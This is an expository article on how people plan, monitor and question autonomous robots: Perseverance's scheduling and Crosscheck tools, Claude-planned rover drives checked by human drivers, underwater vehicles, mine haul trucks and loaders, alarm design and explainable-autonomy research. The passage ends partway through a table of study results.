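Parjan and Gaines report that the rover at first had to discard about 20% of the energy it had saved because the battery had reached its charge limit. A later version let operators mark activities as optional, to run only if the rover had resources to spare. In an informal analysis of more than 300 Martian days, Chien found that 96% of these optional activities ran successfully, adding about 7.7% to the work the team had planned directly.

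An activity marked "optional" on Perseverance will almost certainly happen, so an operator who adds one expecting it to be skipped will usually be wrong. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) explains that the energy forecast made on Earth is still pessimistic. The team leaves optional activities out of the forecast so that it doesn't rule them out, and the rover usually has enough energy for them.

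### What operators had to learn

Experienced operators expected a rover's scheduling program to make clever choices. Hazelrig and colleagues, who designed the operators' side of the system, say people could be surprised by how "dumb" it was. The program doesn't search for the schedule that uses the least energy. The team trained operators to expect that, nine times out of ten, an activity would start as early as they had allowed, even when a later start would have needed less heating.

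If a measurement may start between 9:00 and 15:00 but would use much less energy at midday, the rover will probably still do it at 9:00, so the operator has to narrow the time window. JPL later automated part of this work with a tool on Earth that looks for an energy-saving time within the operators' limits and sends it to the rover in a form its planner can use.

Heating was harder to understand, and a good knowledge of batteries and heaters wasn't enough to predict what the rover would do. The developers had to work around limits in the rover's existing hardware and software, and some of these workarounds cut the safety margins in the calculations to below zero. Operators couldn't see any of this, so the rover occasionally seemed to disobey the laws of physics, Hazelrig and colleagues write. The mission also used three models of the rover's power that engineers still hadn't reconciled in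 March 2025.

Sometimes the rover lost an activity for no good scientific or engineering reason. If heating took longer than forecast, the controller delayed the start, and an activity with a narrow window could miss it. Operators could prevent this by hand, but the work was tedious and hard to keep consistent from one person to the next. The planning software now handles it. When a heated activity has less than 15 minutes of leeway, the software adds a helper activity 20 minutes earlier, which wakes the rover and starts the heating. The extra time awake uses more energy, but the activity is less likely to be lost.

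Hazelrig and colleagues prefer to automate such problems away so that operators don't have to study the software's behaviour. This is in tension with what expert operators asked for in the Bristol study, where engineering understanding ranked first. Perseverance's operators have many other things to think about, and a helper activity that is added automatically saves them work every day. But the same designers found that unfamiliar failures shook the confidence of experienced operators, who could recognise an ordinary command error at once and often knew how to fix it. Because a hidden workaround can make failures harder to deal with, at least one person on each shift should know it is there.

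The team also had to get people to say what they wanted. Under the old method, a scientist could ask for a picture at 11:00 without giving a reason. Now the scientist also has to tell the planner whether 11:30 would do, and whether the picture is still worth taking if the drive before it fails. Hazelrig and colleagues say that users already know what they want and that the trick is "to get them to be upfront about it".

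Chan, Argueta and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up*, suggest that it is hard to record a team's intentions before planning starts. They interviewed ten people who worked on Curiosity, six of whom also worked on Perseverance. Scientists and engineers often worked out their intentions during planning, through repeated conversations and compromises. Some people spent much of their day translating scientists' wishes for engineers or finding out why two requests seemed to conflict. A form filled in before a meeting can't capture an intention that takes shape during it. Chan and colleagues expected this difficulty to grow as rovers became more autonomous, though they did their interviews before the planner came into use.

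Operators also disagreed with the designers about how strict the system should be. When the software combined scientists' time windows, it at first kept only the period that suited everyone, because the designers feared that breaking a promise to a science team would damage trust. If one observation needed 10:00 to 12:00 and another 11:00 to 14:00, it would keep only 11:00 to 12:00. The teams found this far too strict and preferred a looser combination that was easier to use and should still work 99% of the time.

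JPL gave people a long time to get used to the planner. The planning screens let operators enter time windows and dependencies from the start of the mission, while the rover was still following fixed sequences. Before the changeover, more than 150 staff completed a seven-session course with over ten hours of material, and the planner ran three short trials on Mars. Hazelrig and colleagues found that a seminar could teach a simple idea, but lead operators came to trust the planner fully only after seeing for themselves how it worked. The rover collected its first rock sample under the planner about a week after the changeover, although some people had said the mission would never use it for sampling, which seemed too complicated and risky.

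By March 2025, the team was also planning faster, taking just under six hours on average to prepare a one-day plan, an hour less than at the changeover. The team had agreed in advance on what would make it go back to fixed sequences, but it has never done so for normal planning, except for a break when the Sun came between Earth and Mars.

### Simulating the likeliest day

Engineers checking a fixed sequence have only one version of the day to review, but the planner could produce a great many. If each of ten activities can end early, on time or late, there are 3^10, or 59,049, combinations, before accounting for temperature or battery charge.

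The designers first intended to simulate many of these possible days, find the bad ones and change the plan to avoid them. Other JPL engineers had built a tool in 2019 that ran a plan many times and counted how often each activity failed or changed places with another. The operations team settled on a simpler process, in which it simulates the most likely day in detail, fixes any real problems and sends the plan.

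Hazelrig and colleagues argue that the rover's limits rule out most of the alternatives. The cameras mostly need daylight. Three instruments share the mast and can share its heating, and the rover can't use the mast while it is placing an instrument with its arm. Time windows and dependencies narrow the choice further. Activities may change order, but the rover will never drill a hole instead of making a planned drive, because the team doesn't write plans with alternative outcomes of that kind. If the simulation misses something, the rover still has its fault protection.

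This reasoning suits a rover that can usually stop and wait for a new plan better than a vehicle that has to keep moving to stay safe. Even on Mars, it covers unusual conditions less well. In the first year, engineers recorded five anomalies involving flaws in the planner, and the mission lost an activity in two of them. In one of those two, a plan started in an unusual way after reaching the rover through a relay, and the software rejected the file. A simulation of the most likely day would probably not have included that kind of start.

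Operators can make a plan for the most likely course of the day more robust without simulating every alternative. If an early activity might run long and delay a drive past its latest permitted start, they can set a cutoff time for the early activity. They need to spot the risk first, and Chien suggests that software that models how much durations vary could warn them.

### Finding out why an activity is missing

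When a scheduling program puts an activity at an unreasonable time, a person can usually see which constraint somebody forgot to enter. When an activity is missing from the schedule, there is no such clue, so JPL built a tool called Crosscheck to find the cause before the team sends the plan.

Crosscheck uses a scheduler on Earth with the same core algorithm as the rover's. Suppose the missing activity is 40th in order of priority. The tool first runs the scheduler with that activity and only the 20 most important ones. If the missing activity fits, the obstacle is further down the list; otherwise, it is among those 20. Crosscheck keeps halving the range until it finds the first activity whose inclusion keeps the missing one out, which takes about six runs.

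It then checks whether each constraint at that point allows any start time on its own, then checks them in pairs, then in threes, until it finds the smallest group that together allows no start time. In realistic plans, this group never had more than three constraints.

For the two arm activities above, Crosscheck would show that the arm is never free during the missing activity's start window. The operator could widen that window or stop the important activity from starting before 11:00. Agrawal and colleagues describe a case in which an activity needed the drill to be stowed but nothing earlier in the plan stowed it, so the operator had to add that step.

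Energy shortages rarely have a single cause, so Crosscheck explains them by listing everything that has used energy up to a chosen moment, with the largest user first. In one example, heating the driving motors had used about 836,000 joules and heating the arm 583,000, while being awake had used 11,000. An operator who cut a few pictures to save energy would have saved little. The list can mislead, because the 2020 version included energy used before the battery was last full, which can't have contributed to a later shortage.

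The science planners who tried Crosscheck in weekly sessions could usually tell from its notes what to change. People without a background in scheduling were unfamiliar with some of its terms, such as "valid intervals", and needed to know that the scheduler works in priority order. The tool's developers reported this feedback before the rover had landed, and they didn't report a comparison with people working without Crosscheck. Hazelrig and colleagues still listed Crosscheck among the mission's planning tools in 2025.

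Crosscheck depends on a scheduler that follows explicit rules. When the scheduler leaves out an activity, an operator can identify the constraint responsible and change it. There is no such list of constraints for a route chosen by a large AI model, so the people responsible have to judge the route itself.

### Two drives with waypoints chosen by a generative AI model

Human planners normally guide Perseverance by choosing waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, where the rover starts a new set of instructions. Between waypoints, the rover usually steers itself, though planners can tell it to stop at an obstacle instead of going around it.

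Careful planning still helps the rover when software does nearly all the steering. For the record drive of 411.7 metres in June 2025, Maimone and colleagues arranged for the rover to set off as soon as its motors were warm. They also used the tilt of the ground to work out how late it could drive before the Sun shone into its cameras.

Claude used orbital images and slope data to choose the waypoints for the two Mars rover drives of December 2025. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, JPL engineers also supplied data and experience from years of driving. Claude built each route from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote commands in the language that rover planners use.

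The engineers tested the commands on a virtual copy of the rover and confirmed that they would work with its software. According to Anthropic, the test also predicted the rover's positions and any hazards along the way.

The drivers also reviewed the routes and made minor changes. At one point the path went through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Pictures taken from the ground showed the ripples more clearly than those from orbit, so the drivers divided that part of the route into shorter segments. This correction, the only one Anthropic describes, relied on ground-level pictures that Claude hadn't seen. That is hard to reconcile with JPL's statements that the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners and that the route was made without their input. Giving the model those pictures would be an obvious improvement, but the episode also shows why a reviewer should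 have information that the model lacked.

Anthropic, which makes the model, reports that the engineers estimate the method will halve the time needed to plan a route, but the time saved will depend on how long people spend checking. The two drives covered 456 metres, about 1% of the 45 kilometres Perseverance had driven according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026). They show that the model can plan a usable route, but give little evidence of how often it would plan a bad one or whether the checks would catch it. NASA was still testing the tool in August 2026, according to Loupia's *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (2026).

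### Specifying a mission for an underwater vehicle

An AUV crew also needs to say what matters and what can be dropped, usually with far fewer people to work it out. *Supporting Explainable Planning and Human-Aware Mission Specification for Underwater Robots* (Lindsay, Ramírez-Duque and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool under development for this. A software assistant helps the operator describe the mission, a planner generates a plan, and the tool explains the plan and lets the operator explore alternatives.

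Help with describing the mission comes before Crosscheck, which can only analyse constraints already entered. If an operator forgets to say that a survey must finish before the tide turns, the planner may produce a neat but useless schedule. Exploring alternatives could also bring out preferences the operator hadn't put into words. For example, someone who sees that leaving out one survey area would make room for two others may realise that the first was never very important.

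The underwater tool is much less mature than Perseverance's planner, which had run more than 400 plans by the end of 2025. Lindsay and colleagues describe ongoing work and illustrate it with an example mission.

AUV crews could use some of the rover team's methods directly. A crew could give a pipeline survey the highest priority and have the vehicle survey a second area only if it has enough battery. They would also have to decide whether a failed sonar pass should cancel all later passes or only those that need its data. Perseverance's operators can correct a poor choice in the next plan, often a day later. An AUV crew may have no contact until the vehicle comes back, so a condition that is too strict could cancel the rest of the mission.

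## Monitoring a robot that cannot be seen directly

Throughout a mission, the operator needs to know where the robot is, whether it is healthy, whether it is following the plan, and how old this information is. Its age is easy to overlook because a dot on a map looks the same whether the position arrived a second or ten minutes ago.

### How far the robot may have moved

The furthest a robot can have travelled since its last report is its top speed multiplied by the age of the report:

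d = v × a

Here v is the speed and a is the age. The table uses speeds of about 40 kilometres an hour for one autonomous truck at an Australian mine (reported by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues), 1.5 metres per second for an AUV, and 93 metres an hour for Perseverance, its usual pace.

| Robot | Possible movement if the report is one second old | If it is one minute old |
|---|---|---|
| Haul truck | 11 m | 667 m |
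| AUV | 1.5 m | 90 m |
| Perseverance | 3 cm | 1.6 m |

A controller with a live display knows where a truck is to within about one truck length, but if the latest report is a minute old, the truck could be past the next intersection. An AUV crew can usually tolerate 90 metres of uncertainty about the vehicle's position in open water, but not beside an oil platform.

If the AUV may have turned since its last report, it could be anywhere in a circle around its last reported position. A circle with a radius of 90 metres covers about 2.5 hectares. If the report is twice as old, the radius doubles and the area is four times as large.

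Information also ages between reports. Suppose an AUV travelling at 1.5 metres per second sends its position every five minutes, and each report takes a minute to arrive. Just before the next report arrives, the last reported position is six minutes old and the AUV may be 540 metres away from it. A current of half a metre per second could add another 180 metres.

If the vehicle follows a fixed route, an operator can estimate its position by working out how far along it should be. This doesn't work if the software can change the order of the vehicle's tasks. *Keep Me in the Loop* (Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, 2018) describes one such system, SeeByte's Neptune, which lets an AUV leave its provisional plan at any time to take on a different objective. This freedom makes an old position report a less reliable guide to where the vehicle is now, so a short message that the plan has changed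 may be more useful than another position.

Some AUVs send only a "heartbeat", a signal that shows the vehicle is still running but not where it is or whether it is surveying the right patch of seabed. A missing heartbeat may mean the vehicle has failed, but Ho and colleagues point out that a layer where the water's density changes quickly can also block sound.

### An underground loader seen from the control room

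Mine operators have much better links to their machines than AUV crews do, but they still lose information when they leave the cab. Codoceo-Contreras, Hassall and Lynas studied this in *Assessing Situation Awareness In Automated Mining Systems To Improve Safety And Productivity*. In February 2024 they visited an Australian mine that had begun automating its underground loaders in 2022, where they interviewed ten people, including five control room operators, and watched the work for three days.

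The operators followed the loaders through camera views, live readings and traffic-light indicators. The system had no audible alarms, and nobody in the control room could hear the engine or feel the machine shake. Operators couldn't see the road clearly, so they found it hard to prevent wheel slip, which damages the tyres. The mine later added a camera at the rear of the loader.

Control rooms may not need to reproduce the noise and vibration of the cab. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe trials with remotely controlled bulldozers in which picture quality mattered most and motion cues brought no further improvement. The loader mine's extra camera fits that result. However, the trials tested people who were driving, and an operator looking at another screen might still need a sound to notice that something is wrong.

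Operators relied on the system to point out everything abnormal, but they didn't all describe the same alerts. Most were familiar with camera and sensor faults, while only some mentioned conditions in the mine itself. Server problems often cut the Wi-Fi during the visit, and the loaders couldn't run consistently. The visit lasted only three days, so the network may have been unusually bad that week.

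At shift changes, all the operators had the information the next person needed about the loaders and possible hazards, but they had little time to pass it on and did so in different ways. Gaps in the handover can affect people underground. Someone sent to collect a loader has to put up barriers and secure passages, and needs to know what the control room has been doing in that area.

The control room operators also felt isolated, partly because the crew underground worked a different shift. They spoke mainly with supervisors, the dispatch office and technicians, and some had lost interest in the weekly meeting. This isolation affects monitoring as well as morale, because control rooms depend on reports from people in the mine.

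Operators had different opinions about the workload. One found it much the same as driving a loader by hand. Another found the control room harder because it was difficult to concentrate after watching screens for a long time. A third pointed out that conditions underground had put pressure on drivers too.

A study like this can uncover problems the system's designers never considered, such as a shift change that is too short. It can't show how often operators miss a fault or whether an audible alarm would help, because the researchers didn't count missed faults or compare different control rooms.

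### A Swedish mine and a simulated truck fleet

In *What happens to work when mining technology becomes autonomous?*, a study from Luleå University of Technology, Lund followed the change from ordinary to autonomous haul trucks at an open-pit mine in northern Sweden and studied it from the operators' point of view.

The resulting paper, *Autonomy for whom?*, reports that work became safer and more predictable. Operators had more varied tasks but also more procedures to follow, and they spent less time with other people, which put them at risk of isolation. Luleå University of Technology's *Humans remain crucial in industrial automation* (2026) quotes Lund as saying that operators are becoming more central because they now monitor and intervene in a whole system instead of driving one machine.

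The Swedish and Australian operators worked with different machines in different kinds of mine, so the isolation probably doesn't come from one site's shift pattern. The two studies differ on how much the operators' tasks had changed. The Australian operators said theirs had hardly changed, perhaps because a loader operator still looks after one to three machines and reports buckets and tonnage by radio, while a truck controller coordinates a fleet.

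The Luleå study followed the changeover, so it can describe how the work changed at that mine, but it can't easily separate the effect of the trucks from that of the reorganisation that came with them. A company could use the same trucks with fewer procedures and more contact between crews.

Another approach is to give several people the same problems in a simulator. In one study, 15 employees of the truck maker Scania, most of whom worked on developing automated or remotely controlled vehicles, each supervised ten simulated autonomous trucks travelling between two depots. They had to keep the trucks evenly spaced and deal with five events over about an hour and a half.

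The events required different amounts of help. When a bathtub blocked the road, the truck proposed a way around it and the operator only had to approve it. When a puddle confused the sensors, the operator had to drive the truck through it with a steering wheel and pedals. Roadworks slowed the trucks without setting off any alarm, so the only sign was a growing delay shown in the list of vehicles.

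Participants found it natural to switch between watching, advising and driving, which the researchers had expected to be tiring. They had more trouble reaching a loading dock, because the narrow camera view didn't show enough of the surroundings. Several thought ten trucks were manageable as long as nothing else went wrong at the same time. Some were already bored after an hour and a half.

Participants rated their workload after each event, and the ratings did not differ statistically significantly between events. With only 15 participants, a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected. The ratings also varied a lot from person to person. Some felt burdened by having to decide on too little information, while others accepted whatever the system suggested and reported little work. A low workload score can therefore mean that an operator is accepting the system's suggestions without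 question.

Researchers can use the simulator to see how different people respond to the same event, which they could not arrange in a working mine. They can learn little from it about how people behave in the tenth hour of a shift or when a mistake could injure someone.

Mine controllers describe a much busier job than the simulated one. The controller with about 25 trucks, quoted by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, called the work "relentless". Chirgwin saw some controllers go up to six hours without a break. They answer radio and telephone calls and deal with visitors, and callers can't tell whether a controller is already busy. The simulator left out most of these tasks, which probably explains why its participants had time to be bored.

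### What raises and lowers trust in an underwater vehicle

AUV crews have fewer calls to answer, but they have to decide how much to trust the vehicle on very little evidence. Ho and colleagues reviewed the subject for the Canadian military in 2011 and found only two papers directly about how people operate underwater vehicles. Much of their review therefore applies drone research to them, and they say that hardly anybody had measured how large the problems were. They warned that an operator who trusts the vehicle too little keeps checking it, which adds work, or stops using it.

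In *Trust Triggers for Multimodal Command and Control Interfaces*, Hastie, Liu and Patron (2017) tested what changes this trust by comparing two ways of following an AUV, one that reported only in language and one that combined language with other kinds of display. People formed a clearer mental model of the vehicle with the combined interface, and the clarity of that model was related to their trust.

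Certain events, including odd sensor readings, noticeably changed how much people said they trusted the vehicle, and the researchers judged these changes appropriate. This is better than constant high trust, because an operator who still trusts the vehicle after a suspicious depth reading may not check whether it is sinking. But the experiment measured reported trust, and someone can report less trust and still not intervene.

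In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people did 40 rounds of a memory task with an automated aid, and the aid's failures changed their trust more than its successes did. Their trust also depended on the outcome of a round and the contrast between results. The task was on a screen with no vehicle to lose, so the size of the effect could be quite different at sea. If AUV crews react similarly, one odd reading could outweigh a long run of good ones, and showing the vehicle's record beside the warning would help.

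Trust can also change too quickly for a questionnaire at the end of a mission to capture. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (Dekarske, Bales and colleagues, 2024), 65 people commanded a robot arm in a simulated space station and could change their trust rating on a slider at any time. A similar slider in AUV training would let an instructor see which message made a trainee doubt the vehicle, and whether the doubt was justified.

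### What has changed since the early AUV work

The AUVs in the review sent a heartbeat signal or an occasional position. By 2018, SeeByte's software gave crews a map and a table of the vehicle's status, and Robb and colleagues had added a chat program called MIRIAM. Operators could type questions about the battery, the current task or the expected time of recovery. MIRIAM also sent warnings automatically and kept critical ones in view.

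The researchers tested it with 16 people who had helped develop the original map and table display. Each followed a simulated mission at eight times normal speed. The experimenter paused the simulation at set points to ask eight questions in all, some about the present, such as the vehicle's location, and others about the future, such as whether the battery would last to the recovery point. On average, participants answered 85% correctly.

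Participants used the chat for a median of six answers and the map and table for four, sometimes using both for the same answer. Those who used the chat more also answered more questions correctly, with a correlation of 0.72 after the researchers adjusted for differences in how people think about space and diagrams.

Robb and colleagues take this as evidence that chat improves situation awareness, but everyone in the study had both the chat and the map. The more attentive participants may just have asked more questions. Some answers were also easier to get from the chat, which could state the mission's progress in words. To find out whether chat helps, researchers would have to test operators who hadn't built the product and give some of them only the map.

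A chat interface can only answer from the latest data that has reached the surface, which may be old or incomplete if the link is poor. *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications* addresses this with a surface vehicle that relays messages, which makes some of the data more recent. Without a relay, a reply such as "the vehicle is at the survey area" should include the time of the last report, because the present tense makes an old position sound current.

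MIRIAM followed fixed rules, partly because its funders wanted standard expressions, and it failed on questions worded in unexpected ways. A 2026 large language model would correctly interpret far more of those questions. But it could also give a fluent answer that the data doesn't support, so operators would need to see the original report beside the answer.

### When to sound an alarm

An alarm requires no attention until it goes off, but it covers only the faults its designers expected. A continuous display lets an operator notice other problems, though someone has to keep watching it. For an autonomous underwater vehicle, the display also uses up a communication link that can carry very little data.

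The form of the display also matters. The Scania participants made little use of the map, because trucks that were close together on it could be far apart in time. They preferred a simple diagram of the time between trucks, which they had to keep even. Someone watching an AUV survey might similarly learn more from the share of seabed covered than from the vehicle's track.

Operators can miss alerts even when they come with a sound. The loader control room had no audible alarms, but every alert in the truck simulator had a sound, and several participants still missed some. A banner at the top of the screen disappeared after a few seconds, although the alert stayed in a list. Participants' comments suggested making alarms more noticeable and requiring the operator to confirm them. That would reduce the number missed, but each confirmation interrupts whatever the operator is doing.

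Ho and colleagues describe software that marks possible mines in sonar images. It raised so many false alarms that sonar operators distrusted it and considered it more of a burden than a help.

This can happen even with fairly accurate software. Suppose a survey covers 10,000 harmless objects and 10 mines. The software marks 9 of the mines and wrongly marks 2% of the harmless objects, or 200 of them. The operator gets 209 alarms, and only one in 23 is a mine. A stricter setting might halve the false alarms but find only 7 mines. Then still only one alarm in 15 is real, and the survey misses three mines instead of one.

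The right setting depends on how serious a miss would be and how long it takes to check an alarm. If an operator can check each alarm by looking at a picture for ten seconds, 200 false alarms take a little over half an hour, which is worth spending to avoid missing a mine. The same 200 alarms would be too many for the survey if each one required sending a diver. Making checks quicker may therefore help more than changing the setting.

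Drivers in mines face a similar problem. In *Human-systems integration for preventing vehicle interaction fatalities*, Burgess-Limerick reports that vehicle cabs have frequent nuisance alarms, no order of priority among alarms, and radio conversations that compete with the warnings. Alarms get attention partly because they are unusual, so drivers notice them less when a cab beeps all day. Burgess-Limerick recommends removing unnecessary sounds and following a real alarm with a spoken instruction. He also recommends silencing the radio during an alarm, but this would suit a control room less well because controllers need those calls.

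When a system raises too few alarms, the operator has to discover problems unaided. The simulated roadworks, which came without a message, were harder to diagnose than the events that came with one. In the loader mine, operators who expect the system to flag everything abnormal may not look for a hazard it has no sensor for. Operators should therefore have a list of the things the system will never raise an alarm about, and check them at set times.

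Ranking alarms helps when several arrive together. The Scania researchers recommend ranking them by their effect on the whole operation, not just by the state of each vehicle. A truck with a minor fault at a depot entrance can hold up several others, while one with a worse fault in a parking area holds up nobody.

Designers also have to choose between reporting a symptom and naming its cause. Experienced operators want the cause, but working it out automatically is harder and the answer may be wrong. MIRIAM could report a "general electric fault" but couldn't explain the term, which frustrated one participant. The researchers later added definitions, but a definition still doesn't identify which component has failed.

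A confident diagnosis can mislead an operator more than a bare symptom can. If an AUV keeps drifting off course and the display attributes this to the current, the operator may never consider a damaged fin. It is safer to show the measurement with its likely cause and any other cause that would produce the same reading. This takes longer to read, so it suits a slowly draining battery better than a truck about to hit something, when the operator mainly needs to know what to do.

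### How many robots one person can watch

In the loader mine, some operators ran one machine and others up to three. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe a station from which one operator supervises up to four bulldozers, after extensive training that starts with two. The truck simulator had ten vehicles, and the mine controller had about 25. The Roy Hill iron mine in Australia has 78 driverless trucks, and the trade magazine Mine reports that its whole fleet went driverless in late 2025. At about 25 trucks per controller, Roy Hill would need three or four controllers on each shift.

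These numbers depend on how often each machine needs a person. The bulldozer operator drives the first push of each job remotely and then lets the machine repeat it. After 12 passes, the operator has to reconnect even if nothing has gone wrong. This limits how many bulldozers one person can handle, but it ensures someone looks at each one regularly.

Ho and colleagues describe an experiment in which people monitored one, two or four drones. As the number of drones grew, workload rose when people controlled them manually or had to approve each action, but stayed about the same when the drones acted unless someone objected. Situation awareness fell in all three arrangements. An operator may therefore feel no busier with four robots than with one and still know less about each. Asking operators whether they can cope won't reveal this, so a company should also pause a simulation and ask them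 where each robot is and what it is about to do.

Situation awareness in the experiment was lowest when people had to approve each action, a common safeguard meant to keep them involved. Perhaps they were too busy answering requests to follow what the drones were doing.

Average workload is also a poor guide, because calls for help don't arrive evenly. Suppose each truck needs attention once every 30 minutes and each call takes one minute on average. With n trucks, the controller is busy for a share ρ = n/30 of the time. If calls arrive at random and vary in length, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait in minutes:

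W = ρ / (1 − ρ)

With 20 trucks, the controller is busy two thirds of the time and a truck waits two minutes on average. With 25 trucks, the controller is busy 83% of the time and the average wait is five minutes. With 28 trucks, the wait is 14 minutes. The formula somewhat overstates the longer waits, because a truck that is already waiting doesn't make new calls. Even so, the last few trucks add far more delay than the first few, and a manager may think a controller who is busy 83% of the time has time to spare.

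Real calls also come in clusters. Rain can make several trucks slide within minutes, and a network failure can stop many at once. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite supervisors who faced network outages, sliding trucks and breakdowns while doing their routine monitoring. A mine that bases the number of trucks per controller on an ordinary hour will have too few controllers during a cluster.

Giving each controller fewer trucks is expensive, and mines already struggle to recruit controllers. Removing some of their other work may be cheaper. All the controllers Chirgwin interviewed had to write reports on what happened during the shift, though the fleet system could record much of it automatically. In the example above, if nobody interrupted the controller with questions about a report, and each call took 45 seconds instead of a minute, that could cut the average wait with 25 trucks from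 five minutes to about 75 seconds.

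## Asking the robot why it did something

When a robot does something unexpected, the display may show what changed but not why. An AUV that starts spiralling towards the surface could be getting a GPS fix or moving to a safer depth before continuing. The operator may need to know which before deciding whether to intervene.

Operators can ask the robot three questions. They can ask "Why did you do that?" to learn the cause of an action, and "Why did you not do this?" when the robot left out something they expected. "What would stop you doing that?" is about the future, so an operator or an inspector can ask it before the robot moves.

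A record of events may be enough to explain why a robot did something, but to explain why it didn't do something, the software also has to examine an option that it rejected or never considered. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review of how robots can use cause and effect in explanations, adds that a surprising result may come from something the robot sensed and disregarded. If an AUV hits a cable because its software discarded a faint sonar echo as noise, a list of the vehicle's actions won't include the echo.

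### A rover designed to answer questions

Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, propose a robot whose software could explain why it did something. Their example is a wheeled rover that patrols a store where steel drums hold low-level radioactive waste. It takes radiation readings at set waypoints, keeps a minimum distance from the drums and avoids areas of high radiation if it can. Nobody had built the design when the paper was written.

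A rule-based program called a belief-desire-intention agent makes the rover's main decisions. It stores its conclusions about the world as logical statements, or "beliefs", along with its long-term goals and the goals it is currently pursuing. People write its plans in advance, and the program chooses among them as its beliefs change. Learned software does only narrower jobs, such as recognising objects in camera pictures.

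A second program, the Explainer, stores the sensor readings, the beliefs that came from them, and which event triggered which plan. Every other part of the robot must send its information to both programs. Parts may also exchange data directly to avoid a bottleneck, as long as both programs receive the same data.

Suppose the rover is driving from waypoint A to waypoint B and ends up at C. The software would explain this as follows.

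1. The sensors detect something ahead, and the decision-maker records a belief that there is an obstacle between A and B.
2. The rover must not collide with obstacles, so the decision-maker abandons the trip to B and selects a plan for going to C.
3. The Explainer stores the reading, the belief and the change of plan.
4. The operator asks why the rover went to C instead of B.
5. The Explainer finds the change of plan and traces it back to the belief and the reading.
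6. It replies that the sensors show an obstacle on the way to B and that the rover is not supposed to hit obstacles. It can attach a picture of the obstacle.

The same record shows why the rover did not go to B, which was its goal until the obstacle appeared. The operator might also ask why it didn't go to D, but the record contains no decision about D because the decision-maker never evaluated it. The Explainer could test the order "go to D" against the beliefs stored at the time, although Luckcuck and colleagues describe such tests only for future actions.

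They call a test of this kind a "dry run". In their example, a nuclear inspector asks why the rover can't go to waypoint X. The Explainer passes the order to the decision-maker, which tries to apply the relevant plan and fails because, according to the rover's map, X is closer to a drum than the rules allow. The Explainer then puts that reason into a sentence for the inspector. Developers would probably have to modify the decision-maker so that it can start reasoning at the Explainer's request. An inspector could then go through a list of forbidden orders in a simulator before anyone installs the software on the rover.

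A dry run checks the rules against the rover's map. If somebody moved a drum yesterday and nobody updated the map, the decision-maker may accept an order that takes the rover too close to it. Mathematical checks have the same limit. For example, software can prove that this type of decision-maker will eventually register that it has reached its goal, but a rover with a positioning fault could register that while it is somewhere else.

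The explanation can also give the rover's actual reason for a decision but be wrong about what is in the store. If the image-recognition software mistakes a shadow for a box, the Explainer will report that the rover turned away because of an obstacle. The attached picture is important because it lets a person see that there is no box.

Operational missions already have narrow tools of this kind, such as Crosscheck, which shows why an activity is missing from Perseverance's schedule. The waste-store design would extend this to decisions a robot makes while moving.

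### Explaining the software from outside

Most robots don't record the reasons for their actions, and their manufacturers may not let anyone else see how the software works. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to explain a robot's behaviour without access to its decision-making software.

In *Explainable Autonomy*, Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) asked an expert to watch recordings of AUV missions and say aloud why the vehicle was doing each thing. They turned the commentary into a decision tree, a branching set of conditions that leads from a behaviour to its possible reasons, and added it to MIRIAM, the chat program for AUV crews. When an operator asks why the vehicle is spiralling up, MIRIAM compares the tree with the mission's current status and history and lists the reasons that fit, each with high (above 80%), medium or low (below 40%) confidence.

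The answer can improve as data arrives. At first, MIRIAM may give two possible reasons for the spiral, a GPS fix or a move to a safe depth, with medium confidence. Once the vehicle reports that it has reached its survey area, MIRIAM answers the same question with high confidence that the vehicle is taking a GPS fix before the survey. This suits a vehicle that sends little data, because the operator can see that the first answer was provisional.

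The method works with any vehicle an expert can interpret, including one with a learned controller. But the tree contains the expert's understanding of the vehicle, which may differ from what the software does. If an update changes how the vehicle behaves, MIRIAM will keep giving the old reasons until someone revises the tree.

A surrogate model, a simpler program fitted to imitate a more complicated one, is easier to keep up to date. Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2023), in *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, built one for uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles that run SeeByte's software. They collected 5,056 snapshots from ten simulated missions. Each snapshot contained five facts about the vehicle, including its current objective and whether it had found an obstacle. It also contained the vehicle's behaviour at that moment, such as travelling, surveying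 or avoiding an obstacle. They then trained a decision tree to predict the behaviour from the five facts.

To explain a behaviour, the system finds which facts contributed most to the tree's prediction and puts them into a sentence, such as "The vehicle has changed its route because it found an obstacle." An operator can also ask "what if?" questions, such as what the vehicle would do without the obstacle. The system can then change that fact and give the tree's new prediction. Because the tree is a surrogate, the vehicle itself might do something else.

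The tree's predictions were about 90% correct in simulation and 99% correct in a trial on the Charles River in Boston, where two uncrewed boats did a survey together. The trial was probably easier because it didn't include holding position, which the tree had sometimes confused with other behaviours in simulation.

Both figures may also be higher than the accuracy an operator would see. The simulated snapshots were less than three seconds apart on average, so a long stretch of steady travel counts hundreds of times. All the errors on the river were confusions between travelling and surveying, and the researchers suspect that the five facts didn't fully capture the change from one to the other. Operators are most likely to ask for a reason just after the robot changes its behaviour, when the tree is least reliable.

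One of the four explanations Gavriilidis and colleagues give as examples is false. The vehicle had already started its survey, but one of the recorded facts led the tree to predict the wrong activity. Two ways of finding the cause of this prediction also gave different results. The tree had used three of the facts, but a standard method of dividing the credit among them gave it all to the current objective. Operators would see only the resulting sentence, and the researchers had not yet formally tested these explanations with users.

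### Experts preferred several brief reasons

Chiyah Garcia and colleagues tested how much MIRIAM should include in its answers. They recruited 21 people who worked on AUV software, including operators and engineers, and divided them into three groups of seven. Everyone watched the same three mission videos, in which an operator asked two "why" questions and one "why not" question, but each group saw answers in a different style.

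After each video, participants rated how much the explanations had increased their understanding of how AUVs work and of what the vehicles were doing. The table gives the average of these two ratings.

| Style of answer | Reasons given for spiralling up | Self-rated understanding, out of 7 | Trust in the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several brief reasons | A GPS fix, or a move to a safe depth | 5.86 | 72% |
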